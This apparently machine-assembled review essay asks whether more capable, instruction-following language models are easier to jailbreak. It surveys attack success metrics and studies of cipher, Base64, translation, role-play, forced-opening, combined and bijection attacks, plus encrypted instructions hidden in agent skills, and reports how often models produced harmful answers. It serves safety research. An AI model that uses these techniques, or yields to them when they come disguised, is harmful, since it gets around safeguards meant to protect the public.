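# Whether Better Instruction-Following Makes Language Models Easier to Jailbreak

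## What it means for an attack surface to widen

A jailbreak is a way of phrasing or presenting a request so that a language model answers something its developer trained it to refuse. A model's attack surface is the set of input forms that can produce this result, including role-play, ciphers, uncommon languages and long nested instructions. Each form depends on some ability of the model. A harmful request in cipher, for example, doesn't work on a model that cannot read the cipher. Developers keep improving these abilities because ordinary users want models that follow complicated instructions reliably. The improvement might give attackers more ways to jailbreak a model, but it might also make the model better at recognizing what an attacker is after. Researchers disagree about which effect is larger, partly because "wider" can mean several things.

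### How a model learns to obey and to refuse

Developers build a language model in stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months of pre-training and becomes a "base model" with broad knowledge. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pre-training task as next-word prediction, in which the model assigns probabilities to what comes next based on the text so far.

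A base model continues text but does not reliably do what a person asks. Developers make it more reliable through post-training, in which they train it on instructions paired with good responses (instruction tuning), and reward outputs that people prefer and penalise those they dislike (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Instruction-following ability is how reliably the resulting model carries out the instructions in its input, including long, nested or oddly formatted ones.

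Safety training teaches the model to refuse in this process. In its simplest form, developers fine-tune the model on harmful queries paired with refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, to this method, because the model learns to associate refusal with verbal cues in the training queries, some of which are harmless in themselves. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill a python process", meaning how to stop a running program. Comparisons of models need to account for over-refusal, because a model that refuses everything can't be jailbroken but is also useless. For this reason, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audits models for both harmful compliance and needless refusal.

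*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a forbidden prompt by submitting a modified version of it. The attacker is the user, whereas in prompt injection the hostile instructions are in material the model reads, such as a web page.

A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests to the same model, while some other jailbreaks work for only one. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a stricter definition in *Constitutional Classifiers*, a study by the AI company Anthropic. Under their definition, a universal jailbreak must reliably bypass safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draw out detailed, specific harmful information. They require this because a novice attempting something like a chemical weapon would need many correct answers in a row and could not check them.

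### What an attack success rate measures

Most of the evidence comes as attack success rates (ASRs). An ASR is the share of harmful test requests that a given attack gets answered, under a stated budget of attempts and a stated judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the common version as a formula. For *n* requests and at most *K* responses to each:

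ASR = (number of requests with at least one response that the judge passes) / *n*

The success rate counts requests, not attempts, so a request on which 99 attempts fail and one succeeds counts as a success. The rate depends on the request set, the budget and the judge, and a change in any of them can be mistaken for a change in the model.

Request sets often contain items that no policy forbids. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined ten "harmful" prompts about political activities from an earlier benchmark and found only one whose answer would clearly break the OpenAI policy it was supposed to test.

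A larger budget of attempts raises the chance of success even if the attack itself doesn't improve. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1%, at least one of ninety attempts succeeds about 60% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that reported 89% for a method allowed 392 responses per request and 31% for a method allowed only one.

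The choice of judge may matter most. Keyword matching, the crudest method, counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data and measured a 96.0% success rate by keyword matching. When a language model judged whether the responses were specific and convincing answers, the rate was 2.7%. On one of the three target models, 31 of 50 final responses were just the request translated back into English. The study covers three small models and 50 requests, and nobody has independently validated its stricter judge, but the gap is too large to depend on that judge being finely calibrated.

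A judge can also mislead by making different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that if the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate for single attempts is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two systems are equally vulnerable, at 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured rates can still be 46% and 60%. This is a particular risk when comparing weak models with strong ones, because they produce different kinds of bad answer.

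### Four senses of "wider"

The claim that models that follow instructions better are easier to jailbreak can mean that more kinds of input work, that a fixed attack works more often, that the best attack takes less effort, or that the resulting answer is more useful. A model can become easier to jailbreak by one of these measures and harder by another.

Suppose model A understands few unusual formats, and only three kinds of jailbreak work on it, each on 40% of requests. Model B understands almost any format, and fifteen kinds work on it, each on 10% of requests. B is vulnerable to five times as many kinds of jailbreak, but someone who copies a single working one from the internet is only a quarter as likely to succeed on B as on A. Someone who tries every kind in turn succeeds about equally often on both, on 78% of requests for A and 79% for B, if the kinds fail independently. That attacker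 may need up to fifteen tries on B and only three on A, so B takes more effort, but if B is the more capable model, its answers are probably more useful to the attacker.

In 2023, Wei and colleagues tried the same jailbreaks on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and its more capable successor, GPT-4, using 32 harmful requests. A popular role-play prompt worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% of requests to GPT-4. An attack that encoded the request as a string of letters and digits worked on 3% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 34% of requests to GPT-4. For each model, at least one of 28 attacks worked on every request. Whether GPT-4 was "easier to jailbreak" therefore depends on which of these comparisons is used.

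Effort is measured separately, usually in hours of skilled work. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, compares two systems released six months apart. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both, but it took them 10 minutes for the earlier system and over 7 hours for the later one. A yes-or-no test for universal jailbreaks would have scored the two alike. The hours reflect the effort needed to break the whole system, including any filters around the model, so an increase does not show that the model itself has become harder to jailbreak.

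### Three factors in every success

A single attempt at a single request succeeds only if the model understands the format and carries it out, does not refuse, and produces something useful. By the ordinary rule for chained probabilities:

P(success) = P(comprehension) × P(no refusal, given comprehension) × P(useful answer, given both)

Existing scoring schemes contain parts of this. Wei and colleagues label each outcome as a refusal, an on-topic answer or "unclear". The "unclear" label catches many failures of comprehension, but the scheme doesn't measure the quality of answers. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) scores a refusal as zero and any other response by the average of how specific and how convincing it is. That separates a model's willingness from its capability, but a model that misread the request can get the same low score as one that understood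 it and answered badly.

A more capable model should, almost by definition, understand requests better. Its answers should also be more useful, both because it knows more and because jailbreaking it does less damage to its work. Jailbreaks tend to make a model's answers worse (the "jailbreak tax"), but *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured a smaller loss in stronger models. The dispute is over refusal, specifically whether a model that understands a disguised request also recognises that it is harmful.

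A newer model can refuse more often than an older one and still be easier to jailbreak with a cipher, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the older model understands 10% of harmful requests written in the cipher, refuses 20% of those it understands, and gives useful answers to 30% of those it understands but doesn't refuse. The attack succeeds on 2.4% of attempts. Suppose the newer model's rates are 95% for understanding, 70% for refusal, and 80% for useful answers. The attack now succeeds on about 23% of attempts. To get back to 2.4%, the newer model would have to refuse about 97% of the harmful requests it understands. For requests in plain English, the newer model's added capability raises the success rate less, because both models already understand them.

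A high refusal rate is evidence that a model recognises harm only if the model also answers harmless requests. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on harmful and harmless requests in the same disguises. With one disguise, a small Mistral model refused every request of both kinds because it could read none of them, which a benchmark of harmful requests would record as perfect safety. With another, a small Llama model could generally read the text but still refused 99% of both kinds. The paper therefore reports a "harm gap", the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. For the Llama model, the gap was 0.82 in plain text and exactly zero in disguise.

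### Five measures of capability

Studies also differ in what they mean by a "more capable" model. Some compare models by size, the number of adjustable parameters. Size is easy to look up, but models of similar size from different families can differ in ability. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.93 on a measure of step-by-step accuracy, while a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion scored 0.85. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which gives the small model much of the large one's ability.

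Benchmark scores measure ability more directly, though the choice of benchmark matters. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) built a capability scale from many benchmarks. The scale's rank correlation with another such index was 0.93, but its correlation with a ranking based on human preference had a strength of only 0.70.

Instruction-following scores are the capability scores most relevant to the worry about jailbreaks, and they do not always rise with other capability scores. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) found that training for longer mathematical reasoning often made models worse at obeying users' constraints. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models and found that explicit reasoning could make them follow instructions less accurately. The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. Even so, a finding about models that reason better does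 not necessarily apply to models that follow instructions better.

Reasoning time is how long a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. An experimenter can vary it without changing the model, which makes for a cleaner test than comparing two separately trained models. It has also become more important because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

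Release date is the loosest of these measures. It tracks ability fairly well (*The Price of Intelligence* reports a rank correlation of 0.88 across 757 models), but it also tracks everything else developers changed in the meantime. A newer model usually comes with newer safety training, newer filters and some preparation against already public jailbreaks, so a fall in attack success from one year's model to the next may have nothing to do with capability.

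### What researchers expect

Wei and colleagues expect more capable models to be easier to jailbreak unless safety training keeps up. They argue that a prompt can set a model's tendency to follow instructions against its training to refuse (competing objectives), and that a model's abilities can extend to kinds of input that safety training did not cover (mismatched generalization). Larger models can handle more formats, which can be combined, and this may create a "combinatorially growing attack surface". In terms of the three factors, comprehension extends to new formats that refusal does not yet cover.

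AISI says one might have expected the opposite, that more capable systems would resist attacks better even without additional safeguards, but it does not endorse this view. The natural argument for it is that a model uses the same understanding to decode a request and to grasp its purpose, so a model that can understand requests in new formats should also refuse harmful requests in those formats.

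AISI itself instead attributes the strength of a system's safeguards mostly to how much effort and money its developer puts into building, testing and deploying them, and little to the model's capability. On this view, the safeguards of two equally capable models can differ enormously in strength.

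## The argument that capability outruns safety training

Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that mismatched generalization arises because pre-training covers a far larger and more varied body of text than safety training does. As a result, a model acquires many abilities in formats where it has never seen a refusal.

Larger models gain more abilities of this kind, often without their developers intending it. A model learns to refuse harmful requests in a new format only if developers add safety examples in that format, or if refusals learned in ordinary text carry over to it. Wei and colleagues see no guarantee that refusals will carry over, so they think scale can make the mismatch worse unless developers extend safety training to cover the new abilities.

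### Competing objectives

The other failure mode the researchers describe, competing objectives, occurs when a prompt sets following instructions or continuing text against refusing, and it doesn't require an unfamiliar format. One attack in the study told the model to open its reply with an agreeable phrase. The instruction looks harmless, and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model follows it. A refusal is very unlikely to come after such an opening, so the model goes on to answer. Under this attack GPT-4 answered 22% of harmful requests, compared with 6% when the researchers replaced the phrase with a neutral greeting.

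Wei and colleagues argue that a bigger model won't remove this conflict, because the conflict comes from what training optimises. They point to the method behind InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. In simplified form, that method maximises:

reward − β × (divergence from the starting model) − γ × (prediction error on pre-training text)

The reward includes people's preference that the model refuse harmful requests. The other two terms keep the model close to its earlier behaviour, because training on reward alone can damage its other abilities.

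A small calculation shows how this leaves room for attacks. Ignore the third term, and suppose that every refusal of a harmful request earns the same reward and every harmful answer earns Δ less. At the maximum:

odds of answering = (starting model's odds of answering) × e^(−Δ/β)

Suppose the last factor is 1/1,000. If the starting model would answer a request half the time, the trained model answers it about 0.1% of the time. But if a prompt makes the starting model a thousand times as likely to answer as to refuse, the trained model answers half the time.

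This formula doesn't include model size, which fits the claim that scale alone won't solve the problem. Developers can raise Δ for manipulative prompts, at some risk of over-refusal, so the severity of the conflict can change even though the conflict may be permanent under this kind of training. Wei and colleagues suggest that removing the conflict entirely may require building human values into pre-training.

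### Why the attack surface might grow "combinatorially"

In 2023 GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in ROT13, a simple cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet. Wei and colleagues thought GPT-5 might be able to. Each new ability like this gives attackers another format to use, and they can put several formats and tricks into one prompt. If an attacker can combine *n* techniques freely, there are 2^*n* − 1 possible combinations, which is 1,023 for ten techniques and more than a million for twenty. Each additional technique roughly doubles the total, which is why Wei and colleagues wrote of a "combinatorially growing attack surface".

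That figure counts the inputs a model might be able to process, many of which may fail as attacks. The growth is a problem for developers only if techniques that a model refuses separately work when combined. The 2023 results on this are mixed. Three techniques that worked separately on 22%, 25% and 34% of requests to GPT-4 worked on 56% when one prompt contained all three. An attacker who tried the three in turn would have succeeded on about 61% of requests if each technique's success were independent of the others', so this combination reduced the number of attempts needed but did not clearly make more requests vulnerable. The most effective combination, which had more parts, worked on 94%.

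### The 2023 experiment

Wei and colleagues tested 30 ways of presenting a request, including the unmodified request as a control. Their targets included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model. They adapted 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests and labelled every response by hand. They then tried the three best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 with 317 further requests they had not looked at while designing the attacks. At least one of the three worked on 96% of these requests for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude v1.3.

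All three models are long out of date, so their success rates are only of historical interest. The comparison between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 is still useful because it separates failures to understand from refusals. The table shows the percentages of responses to the 32 requests that were harmful, refusals, or unclear.

| Presentation | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified request | 3 / 97 / 0 | 3 / 94 / 3 |
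| First role-play prompt | 97 / 3 / 0 | 75 / 19 / 6 |
| Second role-play prompt | 97 / 3 / 0 | 50 / 47 / 3 |
| Agreeable opening | 28 / 72 / 0 | 22 / 78 / 0 |
| Base64 | 3 / 6 / 91 | 34 / 66 / 0 |
| ROT13 | 6 / 19 / 75 | 16 / 22 / 62 |
| Most effective combination | 3 / 0 / 97 | 94 / 3 / 3 |

Base64 is the letters-and-digits encoding mentioned earlier. To apply the three factors from the previous section, treat "unclear" as a failure of comprehension and count every on-topic harmful answer as useful:

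GPT-3.5 Turbo: 0.09 (understood) × 0.33 (not refused) × 1 ≈ 0.03

GPT-4: 1.00 (understood) × 0.34 (not refused) × 1 = 0.34

Among the requests each model understood, about a third succeeded, so on these figures the whole elevenfold rise came from comprehension.

The estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo rests on three replies, of which one was a harmful answer and two were refusals. One success in three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. Even those three replies may not show comprehension, since GPT-3.5 Turbo also failed a harmless control question in Base64. The data are strong evidence that GPT-4 could read these requests and GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not, but they are almost no evidence about whether the two models' refusal rates differed once they understood.

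GPT-4's results also count against an extreme version of the argument, in which a model refuses no requests that rely on a new ability. GPT-4 refused two thirds of the requests in this attack and 88% in a milder variant that also encoded the request. The latter figure is not far below the 94% it refused in plain English. Outsiders cannot tell whether the refusals of Base64 requests carried over from ordinary text or OpenAI had trained on encoded requests.

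Newer work confirms that an encoded attack works only if the model can read the encoding. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that none of the open models it tested could decode ROT13, and that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could not decode Base64 either, which ruled out those attacks. Two Qwen2.5 models could read Base64, and the larger was no easier to jailbreak. The 14-billion-parameter model gave responses above a low threshold of harmfulness to 21% of requests, and the 32-billion-parameter model did so for 18%.

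### Role-play moved the other way

Both role-play prompts in the table worked less often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both models understood these prompts, so the drop came almost entirely from GPT-4 refusing more often. A third role-play prompt's success rate fell from 66% to zero. The agreeable opening, which relies on competing objectives, worked on nine of 32 requests for GPT-3.5 Turbo and seven for GPT-4, a difference too small to show an effect of capability in either direction.

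GPT-4 was therefore more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 Turbo to attacks that only GPT-4 could understand, and less vulnerable to popular attacks that both understood. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this, although their argument emphasises the new vulnerabilities. Role-play attacks may have succeeded less often because GPT-4 better understood what users wanted, or because it had extra training against prompts already circulating online. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

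Three of the four role-play prompts taken from a public jailbreak site never worked on Claude v1.3, and the fourth worked on 9% of requests. But under two of the four, the model also failed to answer a harmless question about the name of a mythical animal. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, and these results suggest that the training partly taught the model to reject the role-play format itself. The training did not protect the model from other formats, and for each of the 32 requests, at least one attack still worked.

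### How far do refusals carry over?

The argument depends on refusals generalizing less widely than abilities. That may not hold, because the same network both decodes requests and refuses them. Its internal representations of an encoded request and the same request in plain English might be similar, in which case a refusal learned in one format could apply in the other without new training examples.

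Some evidence comes from the "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's internal activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Removing this pattern largely stops the model from refusing. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that a direction computed from English works almost perfectly in other languages in which the model already refuses reliably. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested one Qwen2.5 model in languages with less training text. Adding the English direction cut compliance with harmful requests from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model's internal activity also differed less clearly between harmful and harmless requests in Tajik.

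This pattern gives some support to the idea that capability helps safety. The model's refusals carried over best to the languages it represented best, so a model that improves in a language might also refuse more reliably in it. But the evidence is a correlation across a few languages in one model, and a model can often follow instructions in a language long before it represents that language as richly as English.

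Developers' choices also make a difference. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested models on 200 harmful English requests and their translations, covering 60 languages in all. Qwen3.5-27B answered 0.5% of the English originals and 0.4% of the translations, and refused only 3.5% of matched harmless requests. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct answered none of the originals but 13.7% of the translations. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered more of the originals (13.0%) than of the translations (5.3%). Models of broadly similar size can thus differ even in whether they are more vulnerable in English or in translation, which is hard to explain by any fixed limit on how far refusals generalize.

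Models can also refuse harmless requests. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) gave models requests with the same meaning in different structures, such as plain text, one image or several images. A Claude Sonnet model refused 69% of harmless requests in some of the unusual structures. In another experiment, GPT-4o first rewrote each request in plain English, and the system blocked the request if GPT-4o refused the rewritten version. The success rate of two strong image-based attacks fell from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 13% to 17%. GPT-4o could evidently understand the attacks and recognise most of them as harmful, but did not reliably refuse them in their original form.

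### What would refute the argument

The condition about extending safety training makes the argument hard to test on commercial models. The argument appears to be right if a new model answers harmful requests in a format it can newly read. But if the model refuses them, a defender can say that the developer must have extended the training to that format. Outsiders usually can't check, because developers disclose little about what their safety data contain.

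A decisive experiment would give two models the same safety training, with one format left out of the data, where only one of the models can read that format. If that model refused harmful requests in the format as often as in plain English, still answered harmless ones, and the result held across many formats, mismatched generalization would no longer be a good reason to expect capability to widen the attack surface. The corresponding test for competing objectives would keep the training objective fixed and measure whether prompts that exploit the conflict become less effective as models grow.

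A 2026 experiment reversed the first test's design by keeping the model the same and changing its safety data. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) studied models that can answer a question about an image either in words or by marking a point or box on it. They assembled 15,401 pairs of harmful requests, with the requests in each pair differing only in the kind of answer they asked for. In one example, a model declined to say which group of people in a street scene used drugs, but drew a box when asked to mark them.

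All five models tested refused less often when asked to mark the image with points or boxes than when asked for a written answer. For directly harmful requests, the average refusal rate was 63% for written answers and 19% for marked images. For requests that invited social stereotyping, it was 76% and 17%. Telling the models in advance to refuse dangerous requests narrowed some of these gaps but closed none.

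The researchers then retrained Qwen3-VL-8B with different safety examples. When all the refusals in the training data were responses to text requests, the model refused more of the directly harmful text requests (87%, up from 78%) but fewer marking requests (2%, down from 10%). When all the refusals were responses to marking requests, the model refused about 95% of directly harmful requests of both kinds. The comparison is imperfect because the first set had only 20 refusals and the second had 100. But 20 were enough to increase refusals of text requests, so quantity alone is unlikely to explain why refusals of marking requests did not increase.

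These results are good evidence for mismatched generalization. Developers had taught the models to mark images, but the models' refusals in text did not automatically carry over to this new ability. The results also show that the mismatch can be one-sided and easy to repair once developers know about it, though they cannot repair it for a format they haven't thought of. After training on 120 to 300 refusals mixed with harmless examples, two models refused at least 84% of marking requests on the direct-harm and stereotyping tests.

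### Recognising harm without refusing

The argument that capability protects models assumes that a model will refuse a request it recognises as harmful. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested this assumption with an attack that supplies the beginning of the model's reply, a more direct version of the agreeable opening. In a small Qwen2.5 model, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 3%. The researchers also trained a classifier to detect signs of harm in the model's internal activity, and it still detected them when the model complied. On a scale from 0 to 1, the requests that the model answered under attack scored 0.975, compared with 0.966 for those it had refused without the attack and 0.055 for harmless requests.

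A possible explanation from *HARC* (2026) is that some jailbreaks suppress a model's internal pattern for refusal without affecting its pattern for harmfulness. In Llama-3.1-8B, these two patterns diverge most in the later layers. Shayegani and colleagues saw a similar split in a model that writes out its reasoning. On the stereotyping requests, the reasoning favored refusal 64.5% of the time, yet the model marked someone or something in over 99% of those images.

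Better recognition therefore helps only if training connects it to refusal. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* found that models gave much safer responses to unfamiliar attacks when researchers sampled several responses and kept the best. The paper concludes that the models knew enough about safety, but that ordinary refusal training relied on superficial shortcuts and did not consistently bring out that knowledge. All of this evidence about recognition comes from fairly small models, and the link might be stronger in the largest ones.

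### Combined attacks in 2026

Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) argue in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* that reinforcement learning mainly changes how often a model uses abilities it already has. If so, safety training makes harmful answers rarer without removing the ability to produce them, and an unfamiliar prompt could make them likely again. They tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with three known techniques and report that the attack success rate rose from 14.3% with a single technique to 71.4% with all three combined.

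The study used 70 prompts in seven categories of harm, but its breakdown counts categories, so the two rates are one and five categories out of seven. If the categories are independent, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. One pair of techniques also reached five out of seven without the third, and the breakdown gives a result for only one technique used alone. The experiment suggests that resistance to single techniques doesn't guarantee resistance to combinations. It cannot show that a more capable model would do worse, because it tested only one model.

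*Retroactive Chain-of-Thought (RetroCoT)* (2026) reports a larger contrast on GPT-4o. Three elements of an attack worked alone on 5%, 5% and 0% of 20 requests, and together on 60%. Trying the three separately could have succeeded on at most 10% of the requests, so the combination worked on some requests where no single element did. With only 20 requests, the true success rate for the combination could be anywhere from 39% to 78%, but even 39% is far above 10%.

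How vulnerable a model looks also depends heavily on which combinations researchers try. When Neuwinger and colleagues put harmful requests inside jailbreak prompts in many languages, gpt-oss-20b answered 0.2% of them. It also refused 56% of harmless requests in the same kind of prompt, which means much of its apparent resistance was a reaction to the format.

A high success rate for a combined attack doesn't reveal which of the two failure modes is at work. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) tested models on 40 harmful requests presented as stories, after an earlier study by the same researchers used poems. The paper attributes the poems' success mainly to mismatched generalization and associates the stories with competing objectives, but says both probably operate at once. Shida and colleagues add a third explanation, that handling several demands at once overloads the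 model's safety reasoning.

### Newer models and old attacks

The full attack in *Retroactive Chain-of-Thought (RetroCoT)* worked on 52% to 58% of requests to models in the GPT-4o family and on none of 50 requests to two models in the GPT-5 family. The newer models' refusals identified the misleading framing, while the older models' mentioned only the harmful content. *RetroCoT* takes this as a sign that OpenAI had specifically covered this kind of framing. But a more capable model might also have spotted the trick on its own, and the wording of a refusal doesn't show which happened.

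ROT13 raises the same difficulty. Wei and colleagues correctly expected later models to be able to read the cipher, but at least one such model has refused a harmful request written in it. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how o1, a model that reasons before it answers, decoded the request, noted that the user was trying to trick it, and refused. OpenAI chose this example, though it also reports strong generalization to unfamiliar safety scenarios. The company had also changed the safety training, by teaching o1 the text of its safety policies and how to reason about them, so the refusal may owe as much to that training as to o1's greater ability.

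## Experiments with encoded and translated requests

Larger experiments with codes can come closer than a single ROT13 refusal to settling whether capability helps attackers or defenders. A researcher can keep a harmful request the same and change only how hard it is to read. Asking the model to decode harmless text measures comprehension separately from refusal, and sending harmless requests in the same code tests whether the model refuses harm or just the format. Role-play prompts don't allow this control because they change a request's apparent purpose along with its form. Translation allows most of it, although the amount of safety training a model has had also differs between languages.

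### Early results

In 2023, few models could read a cipher well enough for an attack in cipher to work. *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (2023) reports that GPT-4 could converse in several ciphers. The study also tested other models with up to 180 billion parameters, and none of them could converse in a simple letter-shift cipher.

Translation was the easier attack at the time. The 2026 review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes two early studies of "low-resource" languages, which have little training text. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into such languages and raised the success rate against a widely used model from under 1% to 79%. In 2024, Deng and colleagues found that requests in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to produce harmful content as those in high-resource languages, even when users weren't attempting a jailbreak.

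In *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sent 50 harmful requests to four models, first in a made-up code that all four could read and then in two codes applied one after the other. The table shows the percentage of requests each model decoded correctly and the percentage that drew a harmful response.

| Model | One code: decoded | One code: harmful | Two codes: decoded | Two codes: harmful |
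|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98 | 40 | 92 | 78 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 92 | 66 | 2 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82 | 54 | 8 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90 | 88 | 0 | 46 |

GPT-4o was the least vulnerable of the four models with one code and the most vulnerable with two. When every model could read the code, the larger Llama model was safer than the smaller one, and GPT-4o was safer than Gemini 1.5 Flash. When only GPT-4o could read the code, that ability made it more vulnerable than the others.

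The figures for the smaller models under two codes are doubtful. Llama 3.1 8B decoded none of those requests, yet GPT-4o-mini, the language model used as the judge, labeled 46% of its responses harmful. Handa and colleagues attribute this to partial decoding, because a model can sometimes guess a request from a few recovered words. But the judge may also have mislabeled some responses as harmful.

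### Translated requests and newer models

The gap between languages has since narrowed greatly. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) reran the benchmark from Deng's study on 13 newer models in ten languages. The models gave unsafe responses to 24.5% of requests in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Models varied widely around this average. In low-resource languages, Llama 3.1 8B was 17.4 percentage points less safe and Mistral Large 3 was 8.8 points less safe, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were very slightly safer. The paper describes every leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as within one point of parity, but it reports a 2.8-point gap for Gemini 3 Pro.

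A second benchmark, *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), produced similar results. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect safety scores both in English and across four languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, the other twelve models scored an average of 0.03 lower across the four languages than in English alone. The largest drop was 0.12, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The four-language score includes the English requests, so that model scored about 0.16 lower in the other three languages than in English.

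Some models are safer in languages they know less well. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations and found that 22 of the configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. According to Lee and colleagues, that paper attributes part of the reversal to weaker models' lack of ability. That part would then be due to poor comprehension, not successful safety training.

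Lee and colleagues found a related effect when they tested jailbreak prompts on 14 models in Korean and English. The Korean responses scored about 10 points lower for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. When the researchers asked directly, without jailbreak techniques, closed models were still slightly safer in Korean, but open models were less safe in Korean than in English. Part of the original difference therefore seems to come from jailbreaks that work less well after translation.

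*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, is less optimistic and concludes that vulnerability rises significantly in low-resource languages. Its most striking figure, a 79% success rate against GPT-4, is now only of historical interest. But it also cites a 2026 study of 12 Indian languages in which safety was steadily lower in languages with less available text.

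So plain translation no longer works reliably against the strongest models, though it still works on some others. These comparisons can't separate the effect of greater capability from that of the safety data developers added in more languages.

### Ciphers and newer models

The evidence on ciphers is more mixed. *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (2026) tested harmful requests rewritten in mathematical form. The requests succeeded 50–60% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, 7–31% on GPT-5-mini and 13–32% on GPT-5, depending on the encoding. GPT-5 answered only 2.5% of the unencoded requests, so encoding raised the success rate at least fivefold. Google's models showed no comparable drop in success rates, which ranged from 49% to 78% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash.

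An attacker who tries many ciphers does much better than one who tries a single cipher. *MetaCipher* (2025) reports results for 21 ciphers on 12 models. For every model that didn't reason before answering, more than 93% of requests succeeded with at least one cipher. For the most resistant model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure was 45%. Different ciphers succeeded on different requests, which supports the idea that each additional format a model can read gives an attacker new opportunities.

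*Encrypted Skills Can Become New Security Exploits* (October 2026) measures both how often current AI agents decode hidden hostile instructions and how often the attack then succeeds. The instructions were encrypted inside "skills", add-on packages that extend what an agent can do. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol fully decoded them in 36 cases under a simple cipher and in 131 under a layered scheme. The attack achieved its goal in 44.4% of the decoded cases under the simple cipher and 31.3% under the layered scheme, or about 16 and 41 cases. GPT-6 Sol was less likely to carry out instructions it had decoded under the layered scheme, but the attack succeeded in more cases overall because the model decoded the instructions far more often.

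Other models usually decoded instructions without acting on them. Under the simple cipher, the attack succeeded in 7.3% of the cases that Qwen3.8-27B decoded and 2.6% of those that Claude Haiku 5.5 decoded. Being able to read a code therefore exposes a model to attack, but how often such attacks succeed varies widely between models.

*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) found that newer models could communicate in ciphers they were taught, while older models had produced only gibberish in the same ciphers.

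### Bijection learning

Most of these studies use a fixed set of codes, so a model either can read one or can't. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2024) uses made-up codes whose difficulty can be adjusted, from almost identical to English to completely different from it. Each code is a bijection, or one-to-one mapping, between letters and their replacements. The model learns the code during the conversation and then receives a harmful request written in it.

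Attacks succeeded most often with codes that the models could read with some difficulty. Models understood and refused requests in the easiest codes, and they responded to the hardest codes with nonsense or short, useless replies.

To compare models of different ability, the researchers then gave each one a multiple-choice knowledge test, MMLU, in codes of varying difficulty and plotted its scores against attack success in the same codes. They report that within a model family, attack success peaked at a higher test score and a higher rate in the more capable model, which they call a "stronger-with-scale" effect. If this holds, a more capable model is easier to jailbreak with the code that works best against it, and its harmful answers draw on more knowledge. In Gemini models, attack success kept rising as the codes got easier instead of peaking and then falling.

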